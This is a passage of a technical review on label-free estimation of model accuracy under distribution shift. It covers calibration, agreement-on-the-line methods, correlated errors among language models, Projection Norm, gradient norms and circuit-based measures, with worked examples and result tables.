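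*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) supports this prediction. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made calibration substantially worse on tasks outside the training domain, but adding a reward for calibration improved it. Ma and colleagues gave the model separate rewards for its answer and its stated confidence. This cut calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and improved accuracy about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did. Both methods need training problems with known answers.

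The evidence is mixed on whether long reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, going from low to high effort raised calibration error by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Anthropic's Claude. But *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without long reasoning in 33 of 36 settings. On trivia questions, for example, calibration error was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.042 for a reasoning model built on the same base.

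These results are compatible because Yoon and colleagues counted right and wrong answers together, whereas on questions a model always gets wrong, any increase in confidence makes calibration worse. They also asked models to state their confidence in words and numbers after reasoning about it. Nakkiran and colleagues instead measured confidence by the agreement between sampled answers, and found that reasoning made base models underconfident in mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts gave a different one, so average confidence would underestimate the accuracy of the most common answer. A developer can't assume that a reasoning model is overconfident, or that it is underconfident, without knowing how the confidence was computed.

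### Calibrating on agreement instead of labels

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is often a strong baseline for language models, but it still needs labels. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, replace the labels with the model's agreement with itself. The method, called BASC, has three steps:

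1. Sample two responses to each unlabelled question and record whether their final answers agree.
2. Fit a curve that gives the rate of agreement for each value of a score, such as the average token probability of the first response.
3. For a new question, generate one response and use the curve to turn its score into a confidence.

If second responses agree 70% of the time when the score is about 0.9, a new response with that score gets a confidence of 0.7. A variant, BASC-L, trains a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's hidden state and uses the classifier's output as the score.

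Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and six of them on question answering. When the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 0.197 for raw token probabilities, 0.083 for BASC-L and 0.069 for the simpler version. With correctness labels instead of agreement, the error was 0.051.

They then fitted BASC on one domain and tested it on another. In the language shifts, both domains had the same kind of mathematics problems but in different groups of languages, such as Romance languages in one and the remaining languages in the other. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better for both measures.

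| Shift | Token probabilities, ECE / Brier | BASC-L, ECE / Brier | Agreement among 100 responses, ECE / Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between languages | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.08 |
| Between mathematics datasets | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.07 |
| Between question-answering datasets | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.14 / 0.18 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) that Zollo and colleagues report limits how far average confidence could be from a domain's accuracy, though they didn't estimate accuracy for whole domains. The difference can't exceed the ECE, because overconfidence in some groups of predictions can cancel underconfidence in others, which only makes the difference smaller. For BASC-L, the estimates would be off by an average of at most about 8 points for shifts between languages and 16 points for shifts between question-answering datasets.

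Errors were largest on question answering, although BASC-L also improved most over token probabilities there. It gave almost no improvement between mathematics datasets. The simpler version made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.14 compared with 0.10 for raw token probabilities. The same token probability apparently corresponded to a different rate of agreement in each dataset, a problem that also affects temperature scaling.

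A developer with unlabelled target questions could avoid this problem by sampling two responses to each question and fitting the curve on the target domain. This would not help with mistakes that a model repeats, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has perfect agreement. Measuring agreement among 100 responses to each test question requires no fitted curve, so it avoids the shift, but its calibration error on question answering was still 0.14.

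## Tests of agreement between models

Comparing two models' answers can reveal mistakes that one model's confidence does not. If two classifiers trained on Houston tweets give different labels to a tweet from Memphis, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody has labeled the tweet. The agreement between two models on a domain is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer.

The crudest method uses the agreement between models as the accuracy estimate. A better one also uses the change in agreement from the source domain to the target domain. It needs labels only from the source domain, to train the models and measure their accuracy there.

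### Two lines with the same slope

The better method builds on a regularity called accuracy-on-the-line. Miller and colleagues plotted the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy and found that, on many image benchmarks, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line is straightest after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on the normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large part of the remaining errors. The line is then:

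Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Suppose the slope a is 0.9, the intercept b is -0.3 and a classifier has a source accuracy of 85%. The probit of 85% is 1.036, and 0.9 × 1.036 - 0.3 = 0.633. Converting back gives a target accuracy of about 74%.

The difficulty is finding a and b, since fitting this line requires the target accuracy of several models and therefore target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They plotted pairs of models instead of single models, with each pair's agreement on the source domain against its agreement on the target domain. Where accuracy was on a line, agreement was too, with almost the same slope and intercept:

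Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

Measuring agreement between models requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line's parameters a and b to the agreements, then apply them to the source accuracies to estimate accuracy on the new domain. On the datasets where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either, so widely scattered agreements suggest the estimate is unreliable.

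Baek and colleagues had no proof that the two lines should match, and they call the phenomenon "quite unintuitive". The match doesn't follow from accuracy-on-the-line. In one test, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods fell on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement lines had different slopes. The method therefore relies on a pattern that researchers have seen in neural networks on particular benchmarks.

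### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turned the pattern into two procedures. The simple one, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source data that it did not train on.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the source inputs and on the unlabelled target inputs.
3. Fit a straight line to the probits of these agreements, which gives a and b.
4. Put each model's source accuracy through the formula, as in the example above.

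ALine-S uses the agreements only to find the line. ALine-D also uses how much each particular model agrees with the others on the target domain. For every pair of models, it combines the two formulas into one equation:

average Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) of the pair = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [average Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) of the pair - Φ⁻¹(source agreement)]

The developer knows everything on the right-hand side. Suppose it equals 0.70 for models A and B, 0.60 for A and C, and 0.50 for B and C. The only solution is 0.80 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C, which correspond to accuracies of about 79%, 73% and 66%. Two models would give one equation with two unknowns, so ALine-D needs at least three. More than three models give more equations than unknowns, so ALine-D finds the values that fit best.

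If every pair lies exactly on the agreement line, the two procedures give the same estimates. If the pairs scatter around the line, ALine-D gives a lower estimate to a model that agrees with the others less than the line predicts.

### Results on images

Baek and colleagues tested both procedures on image networks, with 50 models for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for most of the other shifts. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for some of these shifts. The last two are the shifts where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line.

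| Target domain | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Agreement used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2, newly collected photographs | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| fMoW, later satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1, cell images from new batches | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
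| Camelyon17, tissue from another hospital | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam, animals at new camera sites | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

The linear correction matters, because using agreement directly gave errors of 5 to 9 points in all these tests. ALine's advantage over ATC, which uses a confidence threshold, is small on most of the shifts that follow a line, and ATC did better on ImageNetV2. Baek and colleagues note that ATC did worst on models with low target accuracy, while ALine did about equally well on good and bad models.

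On CIFAR-10.2, the accuracy and agreement lines matched imperfectly. The accuracy line had a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of -0.287, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of -0.226. For a model with 95% source accuracy, the accuracy line gives a target accuracy of 84% and the agreement line gives 88%. This difference is about the size of ALine's average error on that dataset. Both lines fitted their own points with an R² above 0.99, so the developer's check would not have detected the mismatch.

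The models can all be checkpoints saved while training a single network, so collecting them takes little extra compute. With only these checkpoints, ALine-D estimated accuracy to within 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

Yu and colleagues later tested agreement as one of ten methods in a benchmark of 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 models. Most of the ten did well on images with artificially added noise or blur, but generally failed on natural shifts. Only two of the datasets, Amazon reviews and CivilComments, were text.

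### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights only slightly, so fine-tuned copies of the same model may make the same mistakes on new text. Their agreement would then hardly fall on the target domain even if their accuracy did. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested how different the copies need to be.

Fine-tuning for classification usually adds a new final layer, which turns the model's hidden state into an answer and starts with random weights. The researchers compared three ways of making the copies differ: new random weights for this layer, a new order of the training examples, or a new random subset of them, usually 10%. They varied one of these at a time and stopped training at different points so that the models would have a range of source accuracies.

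The language tests used 450 fine-tuned runs of two small models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M. Some runs trained on SQuAD, where the task is to find the answer to a question in a passage. Their target was SQuAD-Shifts, which has the same kind of task on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, newspaper articles and new Wikipedia articles. Other runs trained on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their target was SNLI, which has the same kind of task.

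The study reports mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the average error as a percentage of the true value. If the true score is 60% and the estimate is 63%, the error is 3 points but the percentage error is 5%. For ALine-D, the MAPE was:

| What differed between the copies | SQuAD-Shifts Amazon | SQuAD-Shifts Reddit | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
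| Order of the training examples | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Subset of the training examples | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

Only new starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With a new data order or new data subsets, the copies agreed almost as much on the target as on the source, so the agreement line was too close to the diagonal and ALine underestimated the drop in accuracy. The same happened with image classifiers built on the pretrained model CLIP, where the MAPE on corrupted photographs was 15% with new starting weights and about 36% with the other two methods.

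The advantage of new starting weights was smaller in some other tests. For BERT on the Reddit questions, the MAPE was 8.6% with new weights and 9.2% with a new order. When the researchers trained only the final layer of GPT-2 Medium for SNLI, subsets did slightly better than new weights. All three methods also worked when GPT-2 wrote its answers instead of marking them in the passage. That setup has no new final layer, so the researchers randomised the small set of extra weights they trained.

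### Mixing different base models

A developer can also collect models that different companies have pretrained, instead of making copies of one model. The same study fine-tuned eleven base models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, including Llama 2, Alpaca and Vicuna, which have 7 billion parameters each. All eleven fell on one accuracy line, and the agreement line matched it. This surprised the researchers, because image models with different pretraining data often fall on different lines. They suspect that these language models learned from fairly similar text.

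In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, and found that the pretraining data determines the trend. Model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture mattered little. The study measured loss rather than accuracy, but it suggests that models with very different pretraining data might not share a line, which is a reason to be careful about newer mixtures.

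The main comparison combined new starting weights with different base models. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) on the text datasets. The previous section describes the average confidence and DOC estimates. DOC subtracts the fall in confidence from source accuracy.

| Target domain | ALine-S | ALine-D | DOC | ATC | Average confidence | Agreement used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
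| Questions on Amazon reviews | 4.93 | 3.61 | 7.31 | 24.35 | 34.93 | 26.46 |
| Questions on Reddit posts | 3.48 | 3.61 | 9.18 | 19.06 | 30.94 | 26.56 |
| Questions on New York Times articles | 1.75 | 1.64 | 2.80 | 4.01 | 25.96 | 23.46 |
| Questions on new Wikipedia articles | 6.58 | 6.33 | 7.50 | 5.18 | 25.96 | 25.24 |
| MNLI-Mismatched | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 12.00 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| SNLI | 2.10 | 2.90 | 8.40 | 6.30 | 3.80 | 2.50 |

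These are the best results for any label-free method on text so far in this report, but the comparison with ATC makes them look better than they are. On the Amazon questions, ALine-D's closest competitor is DOC, with an error of 7.31 compared with ATC's 24.35. On SNLI, agreement used directly did better than ALine-D and nearly as well as ALine-S. ATC's 12% error on MNLI-Mismatched is also suspicious, because ATC sets its threshold to reproduce source accuracy and so should do well on a dataset where performance hardly falls.

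For question answering, the researchers used ALine to predict F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. They used the confidence methods to predict the share of exact matches instead, because those methods have no simple version for F1. A model's exact-match score can't be higher than its F1 score, so an error of the same number of points is at least as large a percentage of the exact-match score.

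The comparison left out every shift where the R² of the agreement line was 0.95 or less. A developer could apply the same filter, since it needs no target labels, but would then have no ALine estimate for those domains. The twelve excluded shifts were all image datasets. On ten of them, ATC did better than both versions of ALine, often by a lot. With noisy ImageNet photographs, for example, R² was 0.89, but ALine-D's MAPE was 50% and ATC's was 13%. Baek and colleagues, however, had found that ALine-D did better than ATC on their two shifts without a line, so it's unclear which method to use on such shifts.

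The method also failed for pretrained models without fine-tuning. Across checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B, F1 on the source domain was only weakly related to F1 on the target domain, and the same was true of agreement. This matters because people now mostly use large language models by prompting them, without training a new final layer. The study tested short written answers but not long-form generation, where it is harder to define when two answers are the same.

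### When accuracy is on the wrong line

A shift can also reverse the accuracy line, so that the models with the highest source accuracy have the lowest target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) produced this effect with wrong training labels and misleading features.

In one experiment, networks learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's colour predicted the label less reliably in the target data than in the source data, and some of the training labels were wrong. All the networks trained until they fitted every training label. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose.

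More than 400 networks trained on satellite images gave the same result. The region where an image was taken was a misleading clue to its content, and the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The relation was negative only for networks that had memorised all the wrong labels. For the others it stayed positive, though weaker than with clean labels. Misleading clues without wrong labels did not reverse it.

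The explanation is that a network can't fit a wrong label using features that point to the right one. It has to use irrelevant details of the example, and these add up. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers, in which a shift changes only the irrelevant features. Suppose a classifier gives each of k irrelevant features a weight of size 1, and the shift moves each feature against the current answer by 0.5 on average, with a spread of 1. For an input with a score of 10 in favour of the right answer, the chance that the shift makes the classifier wrong is at least:

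1 - exp(-k × (0.5 - 10/k)² / 2)

With 25 irrelevant features this is 12%, and with 100 it is more than 99.9%. More training data can make the problem worse, because at the same rate of wrong labels, a larger dataset contains more of them for the classifier to memorise. In simulations where some labels were wrong, larger datasets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

The line relating source accuracy to target accuracy could also reverse for a fine-tuned language model, since large text datasets often contain wrong labels, but Sanyal and colleagues experimented on images and simulated data. They studied accuracy and not agreement, so it is unclear whether agreement would reverse too. If it did, ALine would find a negative slope and could still work. If it didn't, choosing the model with the best source accuracy would mean choosing the worst one for the target.

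### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Two models can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and agreement alone doesn't show which. For example, two classifiers that label tweets as offensive or inoffensive agree whenever both are wrong, because each tweet has only one wrong label. The invented figures below are per 100 tweets.

| | Houston (source) | Memphis | New York |
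|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 62 | 50 |
| Only one right | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 18 | 40 |
| Accuracy of each classifier | 85% | 72% | 55% |
| Agreement | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| ALine-D estimate with a slope of 1 | | 72% | 85% |

In Houston, agreement is higher than accuracy because of the 10 shared mistakes. The difference is 0.245 in probits (1.282 for 90% agreement and 1.036 for 85% accuracy). ALine-D subtracts this difference from the probit of the 80% agreement in Memphis, 0.842, and gets 0.596, which corresponds to 72% accuracy. Using agreement directly would overestimate accuracy in Memphis by 8 points. The correction works because the shared mistakes raise agreement by about the same amount, in probits, in both cities.

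In New York, the city from the previous section, a word that is an insult in Houston is friendly and appears in 30% of tweets. Both classifiers now get all of those tweets wrong. They agree as often as they did in Houston, so ALine-D still predicts 85% accuracy, when the true figure is 55%. Checking R² wouldn't reveal the error if all the classifiers in a collection had learned the same meaning of the word. Every pair would agree exactly as often in New York as in Houston, so the agreements would form a perfect line.

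The linear correction can therefore correct for shared mistakes that are already in the source domain, but not for new ones that the shift creates. More exactly, ALine-D is right when agreement minus accuracy, with both in probits, is *a* times as large in the target domain as in the source domain, where *a* is the slope of the line.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists ALine, the method of Baek and colleagues, among estimators that typically assume independent errors and fail when models share them. This criticism is too broad for ALine, which doesn't need independent errors, as Memphis shows. It does need shared errors to carry over from source to target in the right proportion.

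### Shared errors in current models

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

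Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. This is a problem for a developer who uses the best available models to estimate accuracy, since those models are the most likely to make the same errors.

Kim and colleagues also treated one model's answers as the answer key, so that each other model's estimated accuracy was its rate of agreement with this "judge". The estimates were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and too low for more accurate models. For example, a perfect model would score only 80% against a judge that is right 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues advise using labelled data to correct the estimate for each pair of models. ALine makes this kind of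 correction using source labels.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, is:

CAPA = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 for the right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for matching wrong ones, or 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models assign to all the options instead of only the chosen one. Observed agreement can be measured without labels, but chance agreement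 depends on the models' accuracies, which take labels to measure.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, and the trend was stronger for models tuned to follow instructions. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

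Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Among 15 models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The degree to which the same models shared errors therefore varied with the questions, and this kind of change could make ALine's correction less accurate. But the correlations also depend on how often the models are wrong, so they do not show how much an estimate would be affected.

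Chen then tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Adding more models therefore exposes fewer mistakes than one would expect from the pairwise correlations. But 17 problems is a small number, and models that all fail on a problem may still give different wrong answers, in which case their disagreement would expose the mistake. Shared wrong answers are a greater risk in tasks with few possible answers, such as labelling tweets.

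*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation may arise because their errors depend on the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with humans is also indirect, because the human range comes from earlier research on other forecasts.

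### Can a better choice of models help?

Choosing models from different families is the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues explain why with a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ:

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 - p₁)p₂(1 - p₂))

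Gorbett and colleagues used a simple probe to read the verdicts of 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, from their internal activations. The average error correlation (ρ) was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when their errors are independent, 8.2% when ρ is 0.26 and 9.8% when ρ is 0.36. The actual share of false claims that both models accepted was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Chen found similar results, with an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on the easier benchmarks, and almost no difference on MMLU-Pro.

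Sampling the same model many times works less well than comparing different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to difficult science and mathematics questions. The consistency of a model's answers had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.59 with whether its most common answer was right. The largest model was the most consistent but no more accurate than the medium one. When at least 80% of its answers to a science question were the same, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller, exploratory check, GPT models also chose the same wrong answers as Claude models, at least the two smaller ones, more often than chance would predict.

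Some shared mistakes can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake, so how often this happens is a lower limit on the rate of shared errors. In the worst case for the models' written answers, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the contradictions alone showed that at least 11% were.

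This check would not help with New York, though, because two models that have learned the wrong meaning of a word would both call a friendly tweet offensive and deny that it is inoffensive. Their answers would be consistent, and only a label from New York could show that they were wrong.

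## Tests of measures based on gradients, retraining and circuits

Measuring agreement takes at least two models. A developer with only one can instead examine how its weights or internal connections respond to the unlabelled target data. These methods give one score for a whole dataset, such as all the tweets from Memphis, but that score is not itself an accuracy.

### Projection Norm

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, proposed retraining a model on its own answers. For the Houston classifier, the procedure is:

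1. Run the classifier on the Memphis tweets and treat its answers as correct. These answers are called pseudo-labels.
2. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained model, as it was before the Houston fine-tuning, and fine-tune it on the Memphis tweets with the pseudo-labels.
3. Fine-tune another fresh copy on the same number of labelled Houston tweets, as a reference.
4. Measure the Euclidean distance between the weights of the two copies. This is the Projection Norm.

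If each copy had only three weights, (3, -1, 2) in one and (1, 0, 4) in the other, the distance between them would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A larger distance predicts lower accuracy. The method uses labels only from the source domain, to train the classifier and the reference.

The copy trained on Memphis tweets can learn about the classifier only from the labels it gives those tweets (pseudo-labels). The less the tweets resemble Houston's, the less the copy recovers of what the classifier learned, and the further it should end up from the reference. Pseudo-labels work better here than correct labels. When the researchers trained the copy on the correct target labels instead, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83 for one image network.

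### The link to a bound for linear models

Yu and colleagues explain the method with linear models that have more weights than training examples. A small case has two features, each with its own weight, and one training example with features (1, 0) and answer 1. Training from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, which are (1, 0). Suppose the correct answer is always the sum of the two features, and the target example has features (1, s).

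| s | Correct answer | Model's answer | Squared error | Weights after retraining | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.89 |

The model's answer is the same in every row, so no method that uses only outputs could detect the growing error. The Projection Norm does grow, but it would grow just as much if the second feature were irrelevant and the model's answer were always right.

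The bound therefore needs three assumptions. The first is a strict form of covariate shift, in which the same linear rule gives every answer in both domains without noise. The second is that the part of the rule that source inputs can reveal is as large as the part target inputs can reveal. The third is that the two domains share the main directions in which their inputs vary, but none of the minor ones. Under these assumptions, the average squared error on the target is at most the square of the Projection Norm times a constant that depends on the target inputs.

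The researchers checked the assumptions on CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects. On most of the corrupted sets, the two parts of the rule differed in size by less than a factor of two. The researchers did not check the assumptions on text, and the bound covers squared error in linear models, not the accuracy of a Transformer.

### Projection Norm on images and on text

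For text, the researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and predicted the models' error on about a dozen other natural language inference datasets, including HANS and SNLI. The table gives R² and Spearman's rho between each score and the true error.

| Test | Projection Norm, R² / rho | ATC, R² / rho | Output entropy, R² / rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, three networks | 0.935 / 0.991 | 0.913 / 0.989 | 0.915 / 0.989 |
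| CIFAR-100 images, three networks | 0.972 / 0.992 | 0.939 / 0.980 | 0.888 / 0.966 |
| Text, BERT | 0.585 / 0.664 | 0.524 / 0.699 | 0.533 / 0.734 |
| Text, RoBERTa | 0.621 / 0.790 | 0.519 / 0.734 | 0.498 / 0.734 |

On text, Projection Norm had the highest R² for both models, but for BERT it ranked the datasets less well than ATC or entropy. With so few datasets, small differences in rho mean little, and the drop in R² from images to text matters more. If the true error varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 15 points, a straight-line fit with an R² of 0.972 has a typical error of 2.5 points, and one with an R² of 0.603, the average for text, has a typical error of about 9.5 points.

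The image test was probably easier because its target sets were the same photographs with 18 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The text datasets differ from MNLI in ways that are unrelated to each other, such as swapped words or mismatched lengths.

Projection Norm also needs a lot of target data. On CIFAR-100, its R² was 0.94 with 1,000 unlabelled images but 0.47 with 100. The method tends to overestimate error under label shift, because the weights change with any difference between the domains, including one that makes the task easier.

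Projection Norm has the advantage of making different mistakes from other methods. On CIFAR-100, the errors of ATC, average confidence and entropy had correlations above 0.9 with each other, but were almost unrelated to those of Projection Norm. Averaging Projection Norm with ATC raised R² only from 0.978 to 0.982, but there was little room for improvement on these images. The paper does not report this combination for text, where there was more room for improvement.

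### The size of the gradient

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, measure only how strongly the target data would push the model's weights at the first step of retraining. They label each target input with the model's own answer if its confidence is above 50%, and with a random label otherwise. They then compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label) with respect to the weights of the final layer, and average it over the dataset. Their score, GdScore, is the size of this average gradient, and it requires neither true labels nor source data.

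For one input with hidden state h, the gradient for the weights of class k is:

(probability of class k - 1 if k is the label, otherwise 0) × h

Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%. The label is the model's own answer, so the multipliers are -0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the gradient is small. If the probabilities are instead 40%, 35% and 25%, and the random label is the third class, the multipliers are 0.40, 0.35 and -0.75. A dataset with many uncertain inputs therefore tends to have a large gradient. If the model is uncertain on the inputs it gets wrong, a large gradient should indicate low accuracy.

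That condition is the calibration assumption in the theory. Xie and colleagues proved that, with correct labels, the size of the gradient is at most the target average of (1 - probability of the correct answer) × size of h. A large gradient would then imply poor predictions, although a small one would not guarantee good ones. But the score uses pseudo-labels, so it can stand in for the true gradient only if mistakes occur mostly at low confidence. On the New York tweets that the Houston classifier gets wrong with 97% confidence, the multipliers are only 0.03. The proof covers the usual ways of measuring a vector's size, but the experiments use a different one that gives more weight to small entries.

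The paper's motivating example has the same gap. For a one-weight regression model c, with source rule θₛ and target rule θₜ, the gradient on pseudo-labelled target data is (c - θₛ) times the variance of the inputs, so it is the same whatever the correct target answers are. Xie and colleagues rewrite c - θₛ as (c - θₜ) + (θₜ - θₛ) and interpret the first term as the distance from the right target model, but θₜ cancels out of the sum.

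The score still did well in their experiments, all on images. The table gives R², averaged over three networks, for corrupted photographs and for two sets of images of everyday objects that vary in style or camera.

| Method | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Office-Home | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Above 0.99 | 0.837 | 0.608 |
| ATC | 0.946 | 0.480 | 0.593 |
| Projection Norm | 0.985 | 0.135 | 0.162 |

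Projection Norm nearly failed on both natural shifts. The gradient norm did better, but its lead over ATC on Office-31 was tiny, and that dataset's three domains give only six pairs of source and target. Its results on Office-31 also depended on the threshold. R² was 0.67 at the chosen threshold of 50%, 0.11 at 80% and 0.50 with no random labels, while on corrupted CIFAR-10 images it was about 0.96 or 0.97 at every setting. In a task with two classes, such as labelling tweets offensive or inoffensive, the more probable class always has a probability of at least 50%, so the random labels would almost never be used.

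### Circuits in vision Transformers

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived two measures from the circuits of vision Transformers. A circuit here is a map of how much each connection between a model's components matters to its output. A connection's weight is the change in the output probabilities when researchers replace the connection's signal with its average over the dataset. Finding a circuit needs no labels, because researchers compare the changed output with the model's normal output.

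Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) is for choosing between models before deployment. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the total weight of deep connections to the total weight of shallow ones. If these totals are 0.6 and 0.2, DDB is ln 3, or about 1.1, and if they are equal it is 0. A higher value predicts higher target accuracy, on the theory that early layers pick up textures and other details specific to a domain while later layers represent more general features.

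Circuit Shift Score (CSS) is for monitoring one model after deployment. It compares the model's circuit on source inputs with its circuit on target inputs. The best version uses the rank correlation between the two sets of connection weights, and a lower correlation predicts lower accuracy. For example, if four connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in importance on the source and 1, 3, 2, 4 on the target, the correlation is 0.8.

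Peng and colleagues report average gains of 13.4% for DDB and 34.1% for CSS over earlier proxies. These gains are differences between averages of R², Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau over all the datasets, so they don't directly measure errors in estimated accuracy. Based on the result tables in Papernotes' *Inside-Out*, a summary of the study, the average is 0.766 for DDB, compared with 0.632 for source accuracy, the best earlier proxy. It is 0.811 for CSS, compared with 0.470 for ATC.

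A developer choosing a model mainly needs to know how the candidates rank by accuracy. The supplement to *Inside-Out* reports results for each task. On PACS, where the domains are photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings, the average rho was 0.88 for source accuracy and 0.90 for DDB. The gap was larger on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where the average was 0.71 for source accuracy and 0.84 for DDB. The candidates differed widely in accuracy, which makes ranking easier. On PACS, average target accuracy was 66 to 70% for each of four kinds of pretraining, but 24% for a fifth kind and 20% for models without pretraining.

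The design of DDB also relied on target labels. The researchers found the contrast between deep and shallow connections by relating circuits to true target accuracy on the same tasks they used to test DDB. One version of DDB had an R² of 0.75 at the best cut-off between shallow and deep layers, but below 0.5 at the other four.

For CSS, the gain depended on the dataset:

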